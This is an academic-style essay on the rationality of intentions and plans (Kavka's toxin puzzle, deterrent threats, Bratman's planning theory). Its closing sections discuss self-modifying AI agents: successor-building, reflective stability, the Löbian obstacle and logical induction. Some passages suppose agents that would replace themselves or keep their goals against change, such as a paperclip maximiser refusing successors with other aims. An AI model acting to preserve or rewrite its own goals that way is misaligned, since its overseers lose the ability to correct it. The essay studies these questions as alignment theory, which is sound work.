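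People sometimes acquire desires in the course of doing things. Someone who joins a card game to please the host may soon care about winning. But card games have attractions, whereas nothing about drinking a toxin makes it desirable. Ruth has to want to drink it more than she wants to avoid a day of illness, and her only reason to have this desire is that it pays to have it. The original puzzle therefore arises again for desire.

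A new desire may also last too long. Mintoff raises this problem for another of Sobel's suggestions, that people value sticking to their decisions. A driver decides arbitrarily between two equally good routes to San Francisco, then learns that the other route has become slightly quicker. He should switch, since he would lose nothing by it, but if he values steadfastness more than the time saved, he has most reason to carry on. Likewise, suppose Ruth's new desire is worth $15,000 to her and the billionaire goes bankrupt overnight. She still has $5,000 more reason to drink than not to, even though the desire can no longer get her the money. On Gauthier's account she would pour the toxin away. Harman could say that she desires to drink only if she gets the money, but a desire like that is hard to distinguish from the commitment Gauthier describes.

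Both answers also depend on the terms of the offer. In Mele's stricter version, the billionaire pays only if Ruth is convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. Gauthier's argument or a new desire would give her a reason, and if she knew she had one, she would not qualify for the money. Mele makes this point about strong-willed people who are committed to carrying out their intentions, and Ted still qualifies under the stricter terms.

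### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Before he invented the toxin puzzle, Kavka wrote about nuclear deterrence in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978). A deterrent intention is conditional, such as the intention to retaliate if another country attacks. *Just Imagine* (2023) mentions an intention that would probably stop a partner from cheating but that a rational agent seems unable to form. Kavka thought the toxin puzzle showed that the same difficulty can affect unconditional intentions.

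A person who makes a threat hopes never to carry it out. She may even be convinced that she will never retaliate, because she expects the threat to work, and still intend to retaliate if it fails. But she cannot intend this if she is convinced that she would not retaliate even if the threat failed.

Gauthier's example is a lane that two farms share. The farmer at the far end plans to stop helping with its upkeep, because he knows that his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it alone. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to her if they share the work, 6 if she does it alone, and 0 if nobody does it. A sincere threat with a chance d of working is worth 10d to her, so it is better than doing the work alone whenever d is greater than 0.6.

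Now suppose that the farmer's threat fails. Carrying it out is worth 0 to her, and she would have had 6 if she had never made it. Ruth should drink because she is still better off after drinking than if she had never formed her intention. By the same test, the farmer should back down. If she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely make the threat.

Gauthier had previously defended the rationality of deterrence, but here he largely withdraws that defence, except for threats that belong to a general policy. Suppose the farmer has a policy of making such threats, and nine out of ten succeed. Even if she carries out the tenth, she gets 90 in total, compared with 60 if she had never made a threat. Carrying it out is then rational by Gauthier's test. But if carrying out the tenth threat would cost her 100, her total would be −10, and she should not carry it out. Gauthier calls threats that would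 bring disaster on the person who makes them "apocalyptic" and holds that a rational agent cannot sincerely make them. A threat of all-out nuclear retaliation would presumably be one.

Mele reports Kavka's suggestion that deterrence could provide a more realistic case like Ted's. A president might be convinced that, after a nuclear attack, the surviving generals would retaliate whatever he ordered. That belief could allow him to intend to retaliate for the sake of the deterrent effect.

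### Are there two kinds of reason?

Kavka distinguishes reasons to have an intention from reasons to do what one intends. The billionaire's money gives Ruth a reason to intend to drink the toxin, and the illness gives her a reason not to drink it. Kavka thinks that when such reasons conflict, the agent must be less than fully rational in her action, her intention, or some other respect. For example, Ruth could win the money if she mistakenly believed that she had to drink the toxin to get it.

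Some philosophers object that the money is the wrong kind of reason to intend anything, because only reasons to act can be reasons to intend. In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) discusses this objection and associates it with Hieronymi and Nishi Shah. A prize for believing that it is raining would similarly give Ruth a reason to get herself to believe it, perhaps with a hypnotist's help, but it would not be evidence of rain. Kavka himself compares intentions to beliefs, so it is a little odd that he credits Ruth with reasons to intend. If these reasons can only lead her to hire a hypnotist, they seem to be reasons for doing that rather than for intending.

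A defender of Kavka's distinction might say that people often have reasons to intend that are not reasons to act. Peter had a reason to decide at nine whether to clean the stove, because his sister needed to plan her day, but this was not a reason to clean it. However, she could have planned her day just as well if he had decided *not* to clean it. He had a reason only to settle the question, whereas the billionaire will pay Ruth only if she decides one particular way. Ted's case is better evidence for the distinction, because the prize leads him to intend to drink even though he has no reason to drink. Anyone who rejects the distinction has to find a reason for Ted to drink or deny that he intends to.

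Gauthier objects to the separation from the opposite direction. He thinks a reason to form an intention can create a reason to act on it, so that Ruth's reason to drink comes from the million dollars after all. Whether he is right depends on the disputed comparison with what she would have had if she had never committed herself.

Rudy-Hiller's own proposal concerns the reasons an agent expects to be moved by, which need not be good. Suppose Ruth knows that she can never resist a dare and that her brother will dare her to drink the toxin. She expects to drink it out of bravado, so she can intend to, though bravado is a poor reason for making oneself ill. Mele's condition gives the same result, because Ruth is no longer convinced that she won't drink. Ted is a harder case for Rudy-Hiller, since he expects to drink the toxin but does not expect to be moved by any reason. If Ted can still intend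 to drink it, then expected reasons matter only because they usually determine what people believe they will do.

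## When does a plan survive the agent's own reflection?

Ruth could not plan to drink the toxin, because she foresaw that by the afternoon she would have no reason to go through with it. Few plans fail so completely, but an agent who reflects can lose confidence in more than a single plan. It may come to doubt the habit of keeping to plans at all. If it can build other agents or rewrite its own program, it may decide that an agent of a different kind would do better. A plan, a practice and a design each need a different test:

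- A single plan survives if, with the plan adopted, the agent still chooses each next step when the time comes.
- A practice of keeping to plans survives if an agent who asks why it keeps to its plans finds an answer that leads it to carry on.
- A design survives if an agent with that design, given a choice of what to build or become, chooses only agents that share it.

An agent can have good planning habits or stable goals and still abandon a particular plan. A person with excellent planning habits will drop a plan to catch a train if the train no longer runs. A machine that would never alter its goals may still change its plans every minute.

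### Carol's lunch

In Harman's example, Carol intends to meet Jim for lunch, and normally she would expect to still have that intention at noon. But if she has arranged for someone to take her there by force, she could lose interest that morning and still arrive on time.

Carol gets to the lunch either way, so we cannot tell from her arrival whether her plan survived. We have to ask whether she would still choose to put on her coat at half past eleven and to turn towards the restaurant at the corner. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, makes a similar point about Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before the Sirens sang. Ulysses managed his future conduct successfully, but only by making sure he could not govern it himself when the time came. In the opposite case, which Ferrero calls a temporally unified activity, the agent takes each step because she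 approves of the whole activity at that moment, and she expects to take the later steps for the same reason.

A plan can survive changes to its details. In one of Bratman's examples, a student keeps her plan to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. Harman likewise thinks that in one respect the unit of intention is a person's whole evolving system of plans. In his example, Carol agrees to read a paper in St. Louis next year and relies on being able to fit it in with papers she has not yet promised to anyone.

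### One glass of wine

Suppose that Carol goes to a party the night before she reads her paper. In the morning she resolves to drink only one glass of wine. She knows that at the party she will think it better to keep drinking, and that the next day she will agree with her morning self again. Bratman discusses a case of this kind, and with numbers it might look like this:

| When Carol judges | Stopping after one glass | Keeping on drinking |
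|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 10 | 4 |
| At the party | 7 | 9 |
| The next day | 10 | 4 |

If making the resolution changes nothing else, Carol will break it, because at the party drinking is worth 9 to her and stopping is worth 7. But her resolution may change these values. If she bets a colleague that she will stop, and the prospect of losing the bet reduces the value of drinking by 3, drinking is worth only 6 and she stops. If keeping her resolutions matters to her, and is worth 3 in this case, stopping is worth 10 and she stops. If it is worth only 1, stopping is worth 8 and she drinks. This is why the test is based on what she would choose *with the plan adopted*.

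The bet passes this test but may fail Ferrero's stricter one, which requires that the effects of earlier steps not goad the agent into the later ones. Carol made the bet to frighten herself, which looks like goading.

She might also stop because she doesn't reopen the question, in which case she carries out her plan without reflecting on it. In the morning, she can take into account the chance r that she will keep her resolution. If staying in her hotel room is worth 6, then by her morning values going to the party is worth 10r + 4(1 − r), which is more than 6 if r is greater than one third. She can therefore sensibly go to the party even if she will probably break her resolution, but she should not count on keeping it when she decides how early to get up.

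### Does self-reference keep an intention alive?

Even if Harman is right that Carol's resolution includes the thought that this very resolution will lead her to stop after one glass, the numbers in the table stay the same. If she gives up the resolution at nine o'clock, it won't lead her to stop, and what she intended in the morning won't happen. The self-referential content lets us describe this failure accurately but doesn't prevent it. Similarly, a woman can write in her will that she will never revoke it, and revoke it the next day.

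On Harman's account, Carol *assumes* that she will continue to have the intention, and an assumption needs grounds. If she knows that she always gives way at parties, she has no such grounds and can't rationally form the simple resolution to stop. So the self-referential content presupposes that the intention will persist. The content may also help Carol realise in the morning that her intention will fail, because it makes her think about how the intention will work. But an agent that merely predicts the effects of adopting a plan will notice the same thing.

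Harman explains persistence separately, by saying that a person's system of intentions has an inertia that keeps it going when the original desire fades. This could explain why Carol keeps to her plan on a dull Tuesday, when she no longer feels like writing her paper but has nothing better to do. But Harman adds that people retain such intentions as long as doing so does not interfere with satisfying the desires they now have, so inertia doesn't explain persistence in the party case.

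Self-reference is more promising in Bratman's account of planning. He thinks plans for different times refer to each other, at least implicitly. In the morning, Carol intends to stop after one glass by way of the intention she will have at the party. At the party, if all goes well, she intends to stop as a way of following through on her morning decision. These references help her coordinate her plans over time. They will not keep her from drinking more unless she also cares about following through, since she can recognise that stopping would be following through and still pour another glass.

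Other accounts supply a motive for keeping to the plan. Velleman appeals to a general desire to know what one is doing. Hinchman (2017) thinks that someone who commits herself expects her later self to be "swept along" by a narrative form of self-understanding. Either motive might outweigh the temptation of the wine. But then the desire or the narrative sustains the intention, and it could do so whether or not the intention is self-referential.

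### Habits of not reconsidering

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks when it is reasonable not to reconsider a plan after learning something that bears on it. A man who has decided to see a play learns, on his way into the theatre, that he could go to a string quartet concert instead. Suppose he would gain 2 units of enjoyment from switching to the concert but lose 3 by thinking the matter over, finding the hall and telephoning his friend. He would change his mind if he reconsidered, but it wouldn't be worth the trouble, so he does better to go to the play.

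He usually can't work this out, since working it out is most of what he is trying to avoid. Bratman therefore looks at the habits that determine when people reconsider. Suppose that reconsidering costs 1 each time, and that in one case out of ten it reveals an improvement worth 5. Over a hundred such cases, three habits would give these results:

| Habit | Cost | Gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
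| Always reconsider | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconsider in the 20 most promising cases, catching 8 improvements | 20 | 40 | +20 |

Bratman's view has two tiers. We judge a habit by its long-term effects, and a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a reasonable habit. Someone with the third habit will miss two improvements without being unreasonable. A habit's long-term effects include its effects on coordination. People who know that you rarely cancel lunch will be readier to arrange lunch with you. Knowing that you won't abandon your book at the first excuse also lets you justify the sacrifices needed for the early chapters.

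J. J. C. Smart raised a problem for moral theories with two tiers. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best effects overall, but you can do more good by breaking a promise you made to a dying man on a desert island. If you accept the rule only because of its effects, it seems superstitious to follow it here. The same problem arises for someone who keeps to a plan out of a good habit when he can plainly see that he would do better to abandon it, even after allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering.

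Bratman avoids this by restricting his theory. If it is obvious that reconsidering would be worth it, and the agent has no special reason to distrust his own judgment, he must reconsider, and the habit no longer applies. Edward McClennen would apply the habit even then, provided that it is beneficial in general, and so he recommends drinking the toxin. Bratman's restriction rules that out, but it also leaves Carol's resolution exposed, because at the party it seems obvious to her that another glass would be better. She can appeal to the exception for distrusting her own judgment, since a glass of wine may have given her good reason to, but a sober person tempted by a second slice of cake lacks that reason.

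Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, objects that Bratman concentrates too much on resistance. He distinguishes inertia, the passive tendency of an intention to last, from reasonable stability, which includes a readiness to reconsider. He adds that people often abandon an intention without reconsidering it, especially where circumstances change quickly. He thinks plans therefore also need "plasticity", a flexibility that suits the planner's surroundings. A driver who finds the road closed may turn left before she has thought about it, and giving up that small part of her plan lets her keep the rest.

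### Does an artificial planner need the restriction?

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines a program for agents with limited time and computing power, in which existing plans limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. Someone who designs such an agent has to decide when it will reconsider its plans. At the end of his later paper, Bratman conjectures that the designer can simply install whichever strategy works best in the long run, even if it makes the program stick to some plans it would do better to drop. Because the designer chooses the strategy and the program follows it, nobody has to justify a rule by its effects and then ignore those effects in a particular case.

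Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, replies that there is no basis for treating people and machines differently here. He holds that intentions resist reconsideration because any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its mental tasks, including reconsidering old decisions. He also denies that reflection can override every rule that governs practical reasoning.

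Smith is right that having a human brain can't be what matters. Doyle's program SEAN records its inferences and can find faults in them, so if given a strategy for reconsidering plans, it might well look for a reason to follow the strategy this time. It would then face Smart's problem, while a person acting from unexamined habit would not. Bratman's distinction works better if we draw it between agents that justify their rules to themselves and agents whose rules somebody else has chosen. However, Smith's scheduling effect can't explain all the stability that people want from their plans. Carol has the whole evening to think about the wine, and having more time makes her more likely to break her resolution.

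### Would a planner endorse its own norms?

Bratman later came to think that the usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why a planner should keep to her plans in a particular case. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) asks whether the norms of planning would be stable under a planning agent's reflection. These norms require her plans to be consistent, to include the means to her ends, and to be somewhat stable over time. A sceptic may grant that planning is useful in general and still ask what is wrong with two inconsistent plans that happen to do no harm, suspecting that the norms express only a liking for a tidy mind.

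Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, lists several existing answers to whether and why planning norms, such as consistency, have force. They include the two-tier view, the view that the norms really apply to beliefs, and the view that they are a myth. His own answer is that the norms track the conditions under which an agent governs her own life. She governs herself at a given time if her actions come from her standpoint on the matter. An agent with inconsistent plans has no clear standpoint, so if she cares about governing herself, she has a reason beyond tidiness to avoid such plans.

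Stability needs a further argument, because an agent could govern herself at every moment and still keep changing direction. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who finds the options impossible to compare. On Monday he decides to stay, and on Tuesday he reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, but Bratman says that by switching between them he governs his life over time less fully.

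Bratman supports this by comparing one person at different times with several people who act together. Suppose you have an interview this evening and will have little time to think, so you decide this morning how to answer the likely questions. You intend to give these answers through the intention you will have this evening, and this evening you will intend to give them to follow through on the plan. The details you add later will fit those you have already settled. You wouldn't make the plan if you didn't expect to stick to it, and this evening you may know that you wouldn't be giving these answers without it. People who share an intention are connected in similar ways. The comparison is only partial, because this evening's intention can't cause anything this morning, but later generations of cathedral builders can't influence earlier ones either.

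McClennen spoke of a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman thinks this goes too far, since the earlier self will no longer be around to respond if the later one breaks the bargain.

To explain willpower, Bratman adds that a planner who governs herself over time has this self-governance as one of her ends. This end can supply the extra 3 that Carol needs at the party. It applies only if her standpoint at the party would favour stopping once the end's own support is counted. If the end is worth 3 to her, it would raise the value of stopping from 7 to 10, so it applies and she stops. If it is worth 1, it would raise the value only to 8, so it doesn't apply. Each case has a single answer, unlike Nora's case on the diving board, where either of two predictions would have been right.

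Bratman calls this end reflexive, so his account does include a state that is about itself. But that state is a standing end concerning Carol's life as a whole, and her intention to stop after one glass can still be about wine rather than about itself.

### The no-regret condition

If caring about self-governance can outweigh the wine, it seems that it could also outweigh a day's illness, and that Ruth should therefore drink the toxin. Bratman wants to avoid this result by appealing to what the agent will think later, since he doesn't think he can avoid it by assuming that people care more about illness than about wine. Carol won't regret it the next day if she stops after one glass, but Ruth will regret drinking the toxin, since she already had the money when she drank it. She would be acting in line with her earlier self but not with her later one. Bratman thinks the later time matters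 because a plan of this kind usually extends to the point where one looks back on it, which he calls "plan's end".

The condition gives plausible results in both cases, but it has two weaknesses. First, whether Ruth regrets drinking depends on what she cares about. Gauthier's ideal agent would see the illness as part of the best course of action open to her and have no regrets. Bratman assumes that Ruth would have some. He could say that she ought to, because drinking gained her nothing, but Gauthier disputes this. Caring about self-governance may also affect what she regrets. If so, her later attitude is not an independent check on whether that end should count.

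The other weakness is that people can be content with bad decisions. A man who quarrels with his brother and resolves never to speak to him again may keep his resolution for forty years and die without regretting it. Bratman's condition implies that his earlier and later selves acted together. This seems to describe his self-governance correctly, but it does not show that he had good reason to keep the resolution.

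Sartre's young man might object that he governs himself on each day and doesn't care about governing his life over time. Bratman argues that agents capable of self-governance over time are under rational pressure to have it as an end, though he does not claim that a creature without the capacity has any reason to acquire it. A planner's other ends can also outweigh this one, and then she may abandon her plan without being irrational. And if the young man's options really are impossible to compare, they may remain so even if he has a small extra reason to stay with his mother.

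### Designs that would build themselves again

An agent that can write programs may be able to choose its own successor. Its design is *reflectively consistent* if the agent would approve building another agent of the same design, and *reflectively stable* if the agent would approve only successors that share the design. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines stability "in some regard" because an agent could insist on keeping its goals while welcoming improvements to its arithmetic.

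A satisficer accepts any option that it expects to be good enough. Suppose that good enough means at least 7, and that the satisficer expects another satisficer to achieve 7.5. It would approve building one, so its design is reflectively consistent. But its design is not reflectively stable, because it would also approve building a maximiser, an agent that always looks for the best option, if it expected the maximiser to achieve 12. Its decision rule allows it to build the maximiser but does not require it to.

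A causal decision theorist chooses the act that will cause the best results. Suppose that next week a reliable predictor will read the program of whichever agent is then running. The agent will be able to take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The predictor will put $1 million in the closed box only if the program would take the closed box alone. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a causal decision theorist will take both, because its choice can no longer affect what is inside, and it will get only $1,000. But today it can still affect which program the predictor will read. If it replaces itself with a program that would take only the closed box, the replacement will get $1 million. By its own standards it should do this, so its design isn't reflectively consistent.

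The replacement might still take both boxes in some such cases. If another predictor filled its boxes last week, nothing the causal decision theorist does today can change their contents, so it has no reason to give up the extra thousand dollars.

A paperclip maximiser cares only about how many paperclips there are. It would normally refuse to build a successor that cared about anything else, because such a successor would make fewer paperclips. It is therefore reflectively stable under ordinary circumstances, but it might not be in unusual ones. For example, if a billionaire offered it a vast number of paperclips to start caring about stamps, it might accept.

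Yudkowsky warns against treating stability as a virtue. A stable design will probably keep its faults as well as its merits. A paperclip maximiser that stayed as it was would be bad for everyone else, while a causal decision theorist that replaced itself might end up somewhat more sensible.

### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Some designs that ought to be reflectively consistent turn out not to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the main obstacle in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). Consider an agent that takes an action only after proving, in a certain formal system, that the action is safe. It can build a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. It reasons as follows:

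1. The successor will meet situations that I can't foresee, so I can't check all its actions in advance.
2. I do know its rule. If it takes an action, there is a proof in our system that the action is safe.
3. So its actions will be safe, provided that whatever our system proves to be safe really is safe.
4. To approve the successor, I must therefore prove, for every action, that if there is a proof that the action is safe, then it is safe.

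To approve a successor that reasons as it does, the agent would have to prove, for every action, that if the action can be proved safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P" only if it can prove P. So an agent that could prove this for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A system that proves only truths can't do this. The agent must therefore refuse to build a successor whose reasoning is exactly as good as its own.

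The difficulty is with proofs the agent has not seen. The agent can check a proof its successor produces and then accept the conclusion. But if it has to check every proof, it must be present for every decision and gains little from having a faster successor. Carol is in a better position when she agrees to read a paper on a topic she has not yet chosen. She trusts her later self to choose sensibly, though she can't say now what she will choose or show that the choice will be a good one.

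One remedy is for the agent to use a stronger system than its successor does. If we add to the original system the principle that whatever that system proves is true, an agent with this addition can trust a successor that lacks it. But it still can't trust a successor as strong as itself, so the systems must get weaker with each generation. An agent that starts with a hundred such additions can pass on at most ninety-nine, and the line eventually reaches an agent that can't approve any successor of this kind.

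Allowing agents to trust their own proof system completely causes a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. On Monday it considers leaving the job to its successor. The successor will either press the button on Tuesday or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that somebody will press the button later. Since Monday's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that somebody will press the button in either case, and it waits. Tuesday's agent and every agent after it reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent proved that somebody would.

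A more promising approach gives up proof as the standard. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. The program comes to trust its own later opinions in roughly the way that Carol trusts hers. Supposing that it will later give a claim a probability above 0.9, it now gives the claim about 0.9 or more. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the program never has to be certain that its later opinions are correct. However, the result holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the program is far too slow for practical use. The result also covers only beliefs, so an agent may trust its successor's opinion about what each action would lead to and still doubt that the successor will choose well.

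Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the most popular logics of belief face the same obstacle, and presents two that avoid it. Such logics help show what a reflective agent could consistently believe about its own beliefs. A designer would still have to explain how an agent that reasons this way could tell a trustworthy successor from one that merely shares its mistakes.
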